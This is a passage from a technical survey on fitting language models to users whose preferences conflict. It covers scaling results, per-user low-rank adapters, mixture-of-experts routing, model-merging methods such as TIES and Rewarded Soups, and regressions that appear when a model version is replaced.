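The broadest measurements come from *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well 45 language models could predict the way groups of people had answered questions in 20 datasets. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than assuming that every answer is equally common. Each doubling of model size raised scores by roughly the same amount. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

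Hu and colleagues then tested five of the strongest models on questions where demographic groups differed most. All five scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when predicting a specific group's answers than when predicting the general population's. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and 1.2 for those defined by gender. These tests do not show whether the gap narrows as models grow, because Hu and colleagues report the size trend only for the overall score.

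Larger models can capture more of what people think, but training them to act as assistants may offset some of this benefit by making them worse at representing disagreement. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after such training and found that it raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them where opinions were most divided. They attribute this to rewarding a single best answer.

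Larger models are not consistently better at judging individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick, from two answers, the one that met the personal criteria of the user who asked the question. In the InternLM2 family, accuracy on questions about society and culture rose from 55.8% at 1.8 billion parameters to 75.0% at 7 billion, then fell to 67.1% at 20 billion. The highest accuracy for any model on any topic was 75.9%.

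Ma and colleagues conclude that size alone does not produce good personalization. But in their main test the models were given only the user's question, so even a larger model had little information about what the user preferred. Some of the accuracy above chance may also have come from general quality, since human raters found the preferred answers somewhat more helpful. When a model with 32 billion parameters was given each user's criteria, its judgments agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the pairs, a far greater improvement than any increase in size produced in the main test.

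*PersRM-R1* (2025) found that larger models were consistently better at judging personal preferences, with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 ahead on most tests. The models received examples from the person whose preferences they were judging. The two results are compatible if size helps a model use information about a user but cannot replace that information. But the tests differ in many other ways, and a specially trained model with only 7 billion parameters reached 93.8% on one of them.

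Even a clearly stated preference can be hard for a model to follow. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures whether models change a text in the way a user asks, for instance by making it easier to read. Larger models within a family came somewhat closer to the request. But models of all sizes had severe side effects, changing features of the text the user had not asked them to change.

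In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether unusual opinions are harder to predict, though they did not vary model size. They used 15 algorithms to predict individuals' ratings of texts in 46 datasets. Predictions were worse for people whose ratings differed more from other people's, and were not measurably better for people who had supplied more ratings. An algorithm may therefore need data from others with similar views as well as from the person, in which case more parameters would not be enough. Careless raters would also disagree with others and be hard to predict, so carelessness, rather than minority opinions, may explain part of the effect.

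### When providers choose a smaller model

Even if a large enough model removed all the interference that comes from limited capacity, only users who got that model would benefit. Each answer from a larger model takes more computation, so companies also sell smaller versions, such as OpenAI's o4-mini. They often make these by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Users of the smaller model can still face interference from limited capacity because the company chose to reduce costs, even when it already has a model large enough to avoid the problem.

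Research on superposition suggests that shrinking a model should most hurt groups that depend on features few others need. If about $m^2/2$ features can have small overlaps, halving the width $m$ leaves room for only a quarter as many, and the rarest features are lost first. The smaller models described above also had sharper conflicts, between languages in the translation models and between objectives in the reward models. In SimBench, Qwen2.5 scored 27.6 with 72 billion parameters and −12.0 with 3 billion, so the smaller model predicted people's answers less well than assuming that all answers were equally common.

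These comparisons are only indirect evidence about compression, because developers trained the models separately at each size. A distilled model learns from a larger one and may keep more of what a small group needs. Compression can also remove parameters from a finished model or store them less precisely, and the damage depends on which parameters change. Canale cites an experiment in which removing about 3% of a model's parameters, chosen for their importance to safety, badly weakened its safety training but hardly affected its general usefulness. Ordinary compression doesn't target one behaviour, but the experiment shows that a model can lose something important to some users while its average score barely changes. A provider therefore has to test a compressed model on each group separately.

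If cheaper plans come with smaller models, the users who pay least will also be the ones whose preferences compete most for the model's capacity. The provider could give them a larger model, so their worse service results from its pricing decisions as well as the limits of the technology.

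## Giving users their own adapters or experts

A developer can also keep most of a model shared and give each user a small set of private parameters. Xie and colleagues contrast this with conditional training, which needs an input that describes the user's preferences. Because the developer trains the private parameters on each person's feedback or past writing, they can reflect preferences that the user never put into words.

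### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's parameters belong to large matrices, each of which multiplies a list of numbers $x$ to produce another list $h$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, which they train:

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those into a change in the output. The adapter has $r(d+k)$ parameters, while the original matrix has $dk$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the output until it is trained.

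In Llama-2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, a typical matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million parameters. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix has $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ parameters. Adapting two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers takes 4.19 million parameters, about 0.06% of the whole model. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of the much larger GPT-3 would take 354 gigabytes with LoRA and about 35 terabytes as full copies.

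### One adapter per user

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave every user a private adapter of this size. Their method, OPPU, first trains Llama-2-7B on a task with other people's data and freezes the model. It then trains one adapter per user on that person's history alone.

With $\theta_0$ for the frozen parameters and $\Delta_u$ for user $u$'s adapter, the user's loss is $L_u(\theta_0, \Delta_u)$. It doesn't depend on anyone else's adapter, so

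$$\frac{\partial L_u}{\partial \Delta_v} = 0 \quad \text{for } v \ne u.$$

A training step for one user therefore cannot change the model that another user gets. Separate adapters also help when users send identical requests, because the system chooses which adapter to load based on the account. One of the two readers with the same article can get 50 words and the other 250. Conflict within one person's history remains, since the same adapter has to fit all of it. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a person's interests change and may contradict each other.

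In the LaMP benchmark, a model predicts, for example, which tag a person gave a film or what headline a journalist wrote. OPPU's private adapters raised accuracy on film tags from 47.8% without personalization to 60.0%. Putting four relevant examples from the user's history in the prompt did slightly better, at 62.2%. Combining the two methods gave 64.5%, so most of the gain on this task was possible without private parameters.

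Adapters had a clearer advantage when the history contained nothing similar to the request. Tan and colleagues restricted each researcher's history to the 100 least relevant items and asked the model to write a title for a new paper. They scored each title from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real one. Adding a past example to the prompt scored 0.475, about the same as no personalization, while OPPU scored 0.493.

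Each user adds another adapter to store. At two bytes per parameter, an adapter takes 8.4 megabytes, so 100 million users would need 840 terabytes. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports about 20 minutes of training per user for predicting product ratings. The developer would also have to retrain the adapters after replacing the base model, since each one is a correction to the old model's parameters.

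Serving many adapters is also awkward. A provider can avoid any delay by adding $BA$ to $W_0$ in advance, but then it can't easily process requests from different users together. *MoLora* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) describes systems that keep the adapters separate and apply a different one to each request in a batch. Its own design can choose an adapter by both customer and type of content, so a single deployment with 64 customers and four types of content handles 256 combinations.

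The amount of data each user supplies may be a harder limit. A private adapter learns only from its own user's history, so separation prevents helpful transfer between adapters as well as interference. The main OPPU test used the 100 people with the longest histories for each task. Tan and colleagues also tested less active users and found that combining adapters with retrieved examples still helped, but less than it did for people with longer histories.

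### Building an adapter from other people's data

Per-Pcs, the method in *Personalized Pieces*, lets users borrow parts of other people's adapters. It groups people with similar histories into 50 clusters and trains an adapter for the most active person in each. It then splits these adapters into pieces, one for each adapted matrix. For a new user, it runs that person's history through the model, selects the best-matching pieces at each layer and averages them.

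Adding a new user requires no training, and the system stores only which pieces to use and in what proportions. Tan and colleagues report that this achieves 99.3% of OPPU's performance on classification tasks with a 38th of the storage. But a user whose tastes match none of the 50 donors' can get only a mixture of the donors' tastes.

A hypernetwork, a network that produces the parameters of another network, can instead generate a new adapter for each user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, P2P. The base model summarizes a user's history, and a second model turns the summary and a few past examples into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork uses this list to calculate $A$ and $B$ for every adapted matrix. Training minimizes the average loss over many users.

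Producing an adapter this way took 0.57 seconds, compared with 20.44 seconds to train one. For 100 million users, one graphics processor would need about two years instead of 65. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a version that runs entirely on the user's device. After making the adapter, the device can delete the hypernetwork's extra parameters.

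All users share the hypernetwork, however, so common kinds of users have more influence on its training. Tan and colleagues found that, for users unlike those in training, a classification score rose from about 0.51 to 0.56 when the training users came from 50 clusters instead of 10. Adding users without adding variety hardly helped.

### How much of an adapter is personal

If separately trained adapters are similar, storing a complete one for every user wastes space. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) measures how much OPPU adapters have in common. It uses the full update $D_u = BA$ for each adapted matrix, because different pairs of $A$ and $B$ can produce the same update.

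For each matrix, they took the adapters of one set of users and found the 32 output directions that best summarized them. They then calculated how much of another user's update lay in those directions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\lVert Q^\top D_u \rVert^2}{\lVert D_u \rVert^2}.$$

The columns of $Q$ are the shared directions, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries. If an update moved the output by 3 along a shared direction and by 4 at right angles to it, coverage would be 9/25, or 36%.

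On four LaMP tasks, the 32 directions covered 54.1% to 67.9% of held-out users' updates, while 32 random directions in the same 4,096-dimensional space covered 0.78%. Sui and colleagues then removed the directions used by the general training that taught the model the task before OPPU began. Coverage fell by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the general training accounts for little of the overlap.

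In their other control, they shuffled the training examples among invented users, keeping the group sizes the same, and trained an adapter for each. These adapters could not reflect any real person's taste, yet the directions the adapters shared still covered 37.7% to 53.6% of real users' updates. Directions from real users covered 14 to 21 percentage points more. Between two thirds and four fifths of the coverage therefore does not depend on which user wrote which example. Much of what a private adapter learns seems to be what any extra training on the task would teach.

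Users can also disagree when coverage is high. Squaring removes the sign, so two adapters that push the output in opposite directions along the same line get the same coverage. A user who wants blunt answers and one who wants gentle answers could share a direction completely and differ in only one number. If so, even sharp disagreements might need very few private parameters.

Sui and colleagues next tested how useful the shared directions were by estimating how strengthening each of eight directions would change the loss. In news categorization, two requests from the same user ranked the directions similarly, with a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.06 for requests from different users. But differences between requests from the same user accounted for 61% of the variation in news categorization and 83% in film tagging. Which directions help seems to depend heavily on the request as well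 as the user.

They also found that a correction calculated from a user's own history pointed towards a lower loss on that user's new requests. Corrections from other people's histories did not do so reliably, even when those people had used similar labels. Restricting the correction to eight dimensions per layer kept 35% of this effect for film tags and 29% for news categories, so a small personal code loses much of the available information.

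### Eight private numbers

LINEUP, the method that Sui and colleagues built on these findings, replaces private adapters with a bank of 32 small shared ones, called factors. The user's history selects 4 or 16 candidates, depending on the task. The current request then determines which four to use and in what proportions. For user $u$ and request $x$, the update to a matrix is

$$D_{u,x} = \sum_{k} w_{u,x,k}\, F_k,$$

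where $F_k$ is a factor and $w_{u,x,k}$ its weight. A user code $c_u$ of eight numbers makes a further correction to the model's internal activity $h$ in one to three layers:

$$h' = h + V c_u.$$

All users share the matrices $V$. For a new user, the system estimates $c_u$ from the user's history and refines it in ten training steps, while everything else stays fixed. The eight numbers in $c_u$ replace OPPU's 4.19 million private parameters.

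LINEUP's shared parts take up 151 megabytes, and each user adds 16 bytes. It needs less storage than OPPU from the 17th user onwards. With 1,024 users, LINEUP needs 151 megabytes and OPPU needs 8.6 gigabytes.

Sui and colleagues compared LINEUP with eight other methods on six LaMP tasks, all using Llama-2-7B. The table gives some of the results. Lower is better for ratings, and higher is better for everything else.

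| Task and measure | No personalization | Per-Pcs | P2P | OPPU | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | 47.0% | 50.3% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories, accuracy | 78.3% | not tested | 80.4% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings, average error | 0.221 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Headlines, word overlap | 0.186 | 0.187 | 0.213 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles, word overlap | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
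| Tweets, word overlap | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.548 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP had the best average on every measure, though it beat the next-best method on news categories by only 0.4 percentage points. It also did better than OPPU on three tests of longer writing. The tests of ratings, titles and tweets used only about 110 requests each, and the reported margins of error reflect variation between repeated training runs, not the choice of users.

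Sui and colleagues found that P2P did worse than OPPU on five of the six tasks, although it had done better on average in the P2P study. That study used randomly chosen users and a different base model, while Sui and colleagues followed OPPU in testing the most active users. Private adapters may have an advantage for users with long histories that they lack for ordinary users.

The eight numbers contribute little to LINEUP's accuracy. Removing them lowered accuracy on film tags from 64.5% to 63.4%, while choosing the candidate factors at random instead of from the user's history lowered it to 49.7%. LINEUP therefore gets most of its personal information from the history, which it consults at every request. It turns the history into 256 numbers, which the figure of 16 bytes per user doesn't include. The study shows that users may not need private adapters, but it doesn't show that eight numbers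 are enough to describe a user.

Some of the gains may have little to do with individual taste. On headlines, OPPU scored 0.215 when trained on one past headline and 0.216 when trained on the full history. One headline can hardly teach a model a journalist's style, so the extra training may have helped more generally.

LaMP also limits what we can conclude from these results about users with conflicting preferences. Its tasks mostly test whether a model can reproduce a person's labels or writing style, and the answer that person gave counts as correct. None covers how a chatbot should treat people who disagree about politics, risk or honesty. Each task also has its own separately trained factors, but a chatbot would need factors that work across many kinds of request, which Sui and colleagues leave to future work.

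### Sending tokens to different experts

A mixture of experts builds separate parameters into the network itself. In many layers, it replaces one block of parameters with several blocks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores every expert and selects the $k$ with the highest scores. If $u_t$ is the internal representation of token $t$, the layer's output is

$$h_t = u_t + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(u_t)\, E_i(u_t),$$

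where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ its weight.

Suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, and the router selects the top two. A common formula, softmax, turns those two scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two experts don't process the token, and a training step on it doesn't change their parameters. The next token may go to different experts, and each such layer selects experts separately.

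Two groups of users interfere less than they would in an ordinary network if their tokens go to different experts. But the router chooses experts using only the token's representation, which depends on the token and the text before it, not on who sent the request. Users who send identical inputs get the same experts, so routing alone can't give them different answers.

In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) examined which experts respond to stated preferences. They trained three open models on requests with descriptions of the wanted style, background knowledge, level of detail and harmlessness. They first trained only the routers, counted how often the routers chose each expert, and then trained only the most frequently chosen experts in each layer.

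To find out what had changed, they used a crosscoder, a network that breaks the activity of the original and trained models into a shared list of features. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 157 of 65,536 features belonged almost entirely to the trained model. One of these responded to words about the audience's expertise, and 52% of the tokens that activated it went to a single expert. Different features generally corresponded to different experts, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

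Islam and colleagues then raised the router's scores for these experts in the original model. This moved its outputs closer to the trained model's than raising the scores of randomly chosen experts did. The experts therefore have some influence on how the model follows preferences.

In two of the three models, though, more than 80% of the features responded mainly to the description of the preference rather than to the answer. The experts that respond to a request for simple language may not be the ones that help the model write simply. The preferences were also artificial and belonged to groups rather than individuals. Gains were smaller on LaMP, where the model has to infer a person's preferences from their past behaviour.

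Shah and Wagle's MoLoRA uses a small router to pick adapters for each token, so a request to solve an equation in Python can use one adapter for mathematics and another for code. With four adapters trained on different kinds of reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen3-8B, a model 4.7 times as large, by 2% to 14% on all four reasoning benchmarks. The smaller model had extra training on reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the adapters separate. Shah and Wagle divided the adapters by subject and did not test users with conflicting preferences.

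Both kinds of routing usually include a rule that spreads tokens evenly, since otherwise a few experts might handle all of them. Islam and colleagues note that this rule discourages specialization. An expert that handles only a rare need would get few tokens, which the rule is meant to prevent. Training only the most frequently chosen experts, as they did, could also leave out those that matter mainly to a minority of users.

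### Separate modules for languages

Languages are a more direct test of whether separating parameters removes interference. Islam and colleagues mention earlier work that identified language-specific experts by comparing how often routers chose each expert. Other researchers have assigned parameters to languages in advance.

In 2022, Pfeiffer and colleagues introduced X-MOD, a model that shares most of its parameters but has a separate module for each language in every layer. The model uses the modules that match the language of the text. Adding languages increases the total number of parameters but doesn't change the number available to each language. X-MOD largely avoided the curse of multilinguality, and its languages still benefited from each other through the shared parameters. Pfeiffer and colleagues could also add a language later by training new modules, with no measurable harm to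 the existing languages.

Blevins and colleagues (2024) separated the languages further by training a whole model on the text from each group of languages. With the same total computation, these cross-lingual expert models did better than one jointly trained model in every language tested.

These results support the view that languages compete for shared parameters. However, both designs have more total parameters than the shared models they were compared with, so some of the gain may come from extra capacity rather than from separating the languages. The system can also choose the module from the text alone, which may not work for two people who disagree about tone.

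### Shared parts and private budgets

Private adapters do not undo the choices made when training the base model. If the base model performs poorly in Finnish because little of its training data was Finnish, a Finnish speaker's adapter starts from that weakness. A rank-8 adapter can change each matrix's output in at most eight directions, and one person's messages contain too little text to teach a language. The shared routers, hypernetworks and factor banks are also trained on data from many users, so they too depend on how much weight training gives each group.

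Users with longer histories tend to gain more. In the news test of Sui and colleagues, OPPU raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point for users with between 1 and 32 past articles, and by 1.8 points with full histories, which averaged 220 articles. LINEUP raised accuracy by 2.3 points after one article and by 3.9 points with full histories. It helped new users more because it shares what the model has learned from other users.

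The developer also decides how many private parameters each user gets. For Llama-2-7B, with adapters on the same matrices as in OPPU, each unit of rank takes about one megabyte per user. Giving 1,000 users rank 8 takes 8.4 gigabytes, and the same space could instead give 100 of them rank 44 and the other 900 rank 4. More parameters per user do not always help. When Sui and colleagues raised the length of LINEUP's user code from 8 to 32 numbers, accuracy on film tags rose by 0.8 points, but word overlap on paper titles fell slightly. These averages do not show whether people with unusual tastes would benefit more from a longer code.

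The best way to divide adapter rank among users depends on what the developer wants to maximize. Maximizing an average over requests favours giving extra rank to the heaviest users, while maximizing an average over people gives them no such priority. If more expensive plans came with higher ranks, a person's private capacity would depend on what they can pay, just as their access to a larger model can depend on it.

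## Merging models trained for different preferences

A developer can train a few models, one for each preference, and combine them to suit each user instead of giving every user private parameters. Model merging combines the models' parameters into one model, usually by weighted averaging. Merging requires no further training, and the merged model is no larger than any of the originals.

### Adding up changes to one base model

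The developer starts with a base model, whose parameters are $\theta_0$, and fine-tunes (trains further) one copy for each preference. The difference between copy $i$ and the base is its task vector, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$. The merged model adds a weighted sum of these vectors to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i.$$

If the mixing weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, this is a weighted average of the models' parameters.

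Suppose the base model has two parameters, both zero. Training for brief answers changes them to $(1, 0.2)$, and training for friendly answers changes them to $(-0.8, 0.4)$. Merging the two models with equal weights gives $(0.1, 0.3)$. The changes to the first parameter almost cancel, so the merged model may lose much of what each model learned. A large update can also dominate the merge, even with equal weights. If the friendly model's task vector were three times as long, the result would be $(-0.7, 0.7)$, and the first parameter would move in the wrong direction for brief answers.

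Averaging two networks trained from scratch usually fails, because they can store the same ability in different parameters. Models fine-tuned from the same base store abilities where the base does, and their parameters tend to stay close to its own. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) shows that when models are this close, averaging their parameters has roughly the same effect as averaging their predictions.

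### Preferences as mixing weights

Their method, Rewarded Soups, trains one model for each reward and uses the user's preference vector as the mixing weights. It relies on the merged model scoring at least as well on each reward $R_k$ as the weighted average of the separate models' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

Rame and colleagues found that this held in tests on text, images and simulated walking, but they have no general proof.

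In one test, two copies of LLaMA-7B were trained to summarize news, one rewarded for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. Merging the copies in different proportions gave almost as good a range of trade-offs as training a new model for each proportion. The area between the trade-off curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 with merging and 0.340 with separate training. On Reddit posts, merging did slightly better than separate training, with an area of 1.176 compared with 1.186.

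Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used six preferences in three opposing pairs: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained one copy of Tulu-7B for each preference and merged three copies at a time, one from each pair. They compared the merged models with a single model trained to follow preferences in its prompt. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 preferred the merged models' answers in 53% of comparisons. Human raters preferred them in only 44%. GPT-4 had also supplied the preference labels for training, so the human ratings are better evidence.

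Merging reduced the training needed to add preferences. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of combinations rose from 8 to 16, but they trained only two more models. For ten opposing pairs, a developer would need to train 20 models to cover all 1,024 combinations.

This study shows that one person's wishes about different qualities can be combined. However, no merge combined two opposing preferences, so the study doesn't test a compromise between someone who wants concise answers and someone who wants thorough ones.

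Using preference weights as mixing weights can also miss the best compromise. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, $x$ and $y$. Written as losses, their two objectives are

$$L_1 = (x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2, \qquad L_2 = (x-3)^2 + 4(y+1)^2.$$

The separately trained models are at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. For a user who weights both objectives equally, merging the models with equal weights gives $(2, 0)$, with an average loss of 3.5. The best point is $(2, -0.6)$, with an average loss of 2.6. As $y$ moves away from each model's value, the second loss rises four times as fast as the first, so the best $y$ is closer to the second model's value. Changing the mixing weights moves $x$ and $y$ together, so even the best weights, about 0.29 and 0.71, give an average loss of 2.86.

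The equal merge isn't on the Pareto frontier. Its losses are 2 and 5, while the point $(1.6, -0.26)$ has lower losses on both objectives, about 1.95 and 4.15.

Xie and colleagues therefore train each model on a mixture of objectives before merging. In the example, one model weights the objectives 0.6 and 0.4, and the other weights them 0.4 and 0.6. Merging these models equally gives $(2, -0.58)$, which is almost the best point.

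Merging can hurt users with extreme preferences. Under a formula in *Merge and Guide* (2025), a user who cares only about the first objective would need mixing weights of 3 and −2. The merged model would be at about $(1, 0.06)$, with a loss of 0.87, whereas a model trained on that objective alone has a loss of zero.

### Resolving opposite signs

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, TIES, meant to keep task vectors from cancelling. It first keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, typically the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining entries and averages only those with the same sign as the total.

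Without the trimming step, TIES merges the task vectors $(1, 0.2)$ for brief answers and $(-0.8, 0.4)$ for friendly answers into $(1, 0.3)$. The first parameter keeps the whole change for brief answers and none of the change for friendly ones.

On seven language tasks with T5-Large, TIES averaged 76.9, compared with 59.6 for plain averaging of the models' parameters. Separate models averaged 88.8, and one model trained on all the tasks averaged 88.1. Merging therefore lowered scores far more than sharing parameters during training did.

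The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes TIES as particularly valuable for models trained on conflicting values because it preserves the dominant signal in each parameter. But that signal is the one with the largest total change, which may not come from the largest group of users.

In the earlier example, 80% of users (group A) want the output 0 and 20% (group B) want 1. Suppose the output is itself a parameter, with a value of 0.3 in the base model. A's model lowers it by 0.3 and B's raises it by 0.7. TIES keeps the upward change because it is larger, so everyone gets 1. B's change is larger because the base value was further from the output B wants. Multiplying each task vector by the group's share of users would make TIES keep the downward change instead.

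Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, trained separate adapters for following instructions, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. The gradients for the four values disagreed in sign for about 71% of the parameters they checked, but were moderately aligned overall. When merging the adapters, they give more weight to changes that should improve the value each adapter was trained for, then train the merged model further.

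With Qwen2.5-7B, MAPES averaged 49.0 on five benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for a plain average of the adapters and 42.3 for ordinary direct preference optimization. Kim and Lee attribute most of the recovery after merging to the further training. The plain average had no further training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the merging rule itself.

Differences in how models represent the same inputs may explain failed merges better than opposite signs do. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged all 28 pairs of eight models, each trained for a different language task. The difference between two models' representations significantly predicted the loss in performance for four of the five merging methods. None of the four measures of conflict between parameters, including how often signs differed,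 significantly predicted it.

This may be because, if two models' representations are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the merged model's must be at least $\Delta/2$ from one of them. In one group of eight adapters, the worst-affected task lost 71% of its score. Replacing that task with a more compatible one kept the worst loss below 20%. Cao and colleagues did not test conflicting preferences, but models trained to give opposite answers to the same request may well represent it differently.

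### Merging more models

To measure how the number of models matters, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained experts in nine domains, such as algebra, biology and code. Here an expert is a whole specialized model or its adapter, unlike the experts inside a mixture of experts. They tested 10,866 merged models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and fitted the average loss with

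$$L = L_* + \frac{B}{N^\beta} + \frac{A}{N^\gamma(k+b)},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $k$ is the number of merged experts, and the other symbols are fitted constants.

The first two terms set a minimum loss that a larger base model can lower but merging more experts cannot. With all nine experts merged, the average loss was 0.739 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.430 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The third term shrinks as $k$ grows, and six experts gave about 90% of the improvement that nine did.

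Averaging explains most of this pattern. Suppose each task vector is the sum of a part common to all experts and an independent random part. Averaging $k$ vectors keeps the common part and divides the variance of the random part by $k$. Adding a second expert therefore removes half of that variance, while adding a ninth removes only another 1.4% of the original amount.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, extend the argument to correlated experts. If every pair of task vectors has correlation $\rho$ and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the merged vector's variance is

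$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.6 for two experts and 0.36 for five, and it never falls below 0.2. In tests that merged adapters using a search method called GENOME, accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 64.5% with two adapters to 71.1% with six, then fell to 69.9% with ten. The theory treats parameter changes as normally distributed random numbers, and lower variance does not guarantee better answers.

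The average can also improve while some users get worse results. The scaling law averages over merges that include a given domain's own expert and merges that don't, so adding experts makes each domain more likely to be covered. Yadav and colleagues instead compared each task with its own specialized model and found that performance fell as they merged more tasks. The two results are compatible. Merging an algebra expert with eight others at equal weights keeps only a ninth of its changes. A group that already has a suitable model can therefore get worse results with each expert added.

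### When better experts merge worse

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, found that training expert models for longer can improve the experts but make the merged model worse. They varied how long they trained T5-Base on seven language tasks. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the experts' average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, while the merged model's accuracy fell by 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points with six of the seven merging methods. The exception was plain averaging, which did worse overall. The drop could be larger with adapters, and one set of image adapters merged with TIES lost over 16 points.

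The explanation seems to be what the experts learn late in training. In the image tests, after the first 100 steps, the hardest 10% of examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss. Memorizing these examples requires specific parameter changes that are more likely to conflict with changes in other models. More than half of the examples that the experts got right but the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%.

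Some hard examples have wrong labels, but others are just unusual, so merging may do the most harm to people with unusual needs. Leaving the hard examples out of training made the merged models worse. It worked better to stop training early. When Horoi and colleagues stopped training each T5 expert soon after its accuracy levelled off, the model merged with TIES scored 77.0%, compared with 72.2% when the experts were trained for 2,048 steps.

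The type of training also affects how much performance drops when models are merged. *Enough is as good as a feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning. Merging pairs of models with TIES reduced average performance by 19% after supervised training and by 7.1% after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also changed the parameters less than supervised training did. In mathematics, the task vector had a length of 0.78 after reinforcement learning and 6.5 after supervised training. One reason is that the training signal weakens once most of a model's answers succeed. These results are encouraging for Rewarded Soups, which uses reinforcement learning, but all five tasks had answers that a computer could check, and none involved users who disagreed about what a good answer was.

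### One merged model or one for each user

Merging lets a developer train a model for each preference before anyone decides how much each preference should count. Someone makes that decision later by setting the mixing weights, a few visible numbers that a provider can change for each request. Two people who send the same article can therefore get summaries of different lengths, as they can with private adapters.

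Merging separately trained models is flexible but can reduce quality. MAESTRO, which trains a single model, did better than averaging separate models in most comparisons. LambdaMix keeps the flexibility but trains its adapters together.

A provider that merges the models once for everyone has to choose a single set of mixing weights. Suppose the separate models for groups A and B output 0 and 1, and the output is again a parameter. Mixing weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give everyone 0.2, the same result as training one model on the average squared loss. Equal mixing weights give 0.5, as equal training weights did. Mixing weights are easier to inspect than the effects of data shares, but a long task vector or the sign rule in TIES can still give one group more influence than its share of the mixing weights.

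## When a new model version leaves some users worse off

When a developer replaces a model, many of its users get the new version at once. Developers usually justify the replacement with a higher average score, but an average can rise while some people get worse answers. Suppose the old version handles 70% of everyone's requests well. The new version handles 80% well for four fifths of users and 60% for the rest. The average is now

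$$0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.76,$$

which is six points higher than before, although one user in five has lost ten points. The average would be the same if everyone had gained six points.

### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Measured as shares of all cases, flips account for the whole change in accuracy:

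$$\text{new accuracy} - \text{old accuracy} = \text{positive flips} - \text{negative flips}.$$

A rise from 70% to 76% could come from 6% positive flips and no negative ones, or from 30% positive flips and 24% negative ones.

Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. Some divide the number of negative flips by the total number of cases, and others divide it by the number the old version got right. If the old version got 70 of 100 cases right and 24 of those are negative flips, the rate is 24% by the first definition and 34% by the second.

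Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of old and new open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They set aside one pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, because the new model was much stronger. In the other five, the new model failed on 2.6% to 55.2% of the questions the old model had answered correctly, depending on the update and the test. The table gives some examples.

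| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Formerly correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programming tasks | +2.2 | 10.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Multiple-choice questions | +14.2 | 24.7% |
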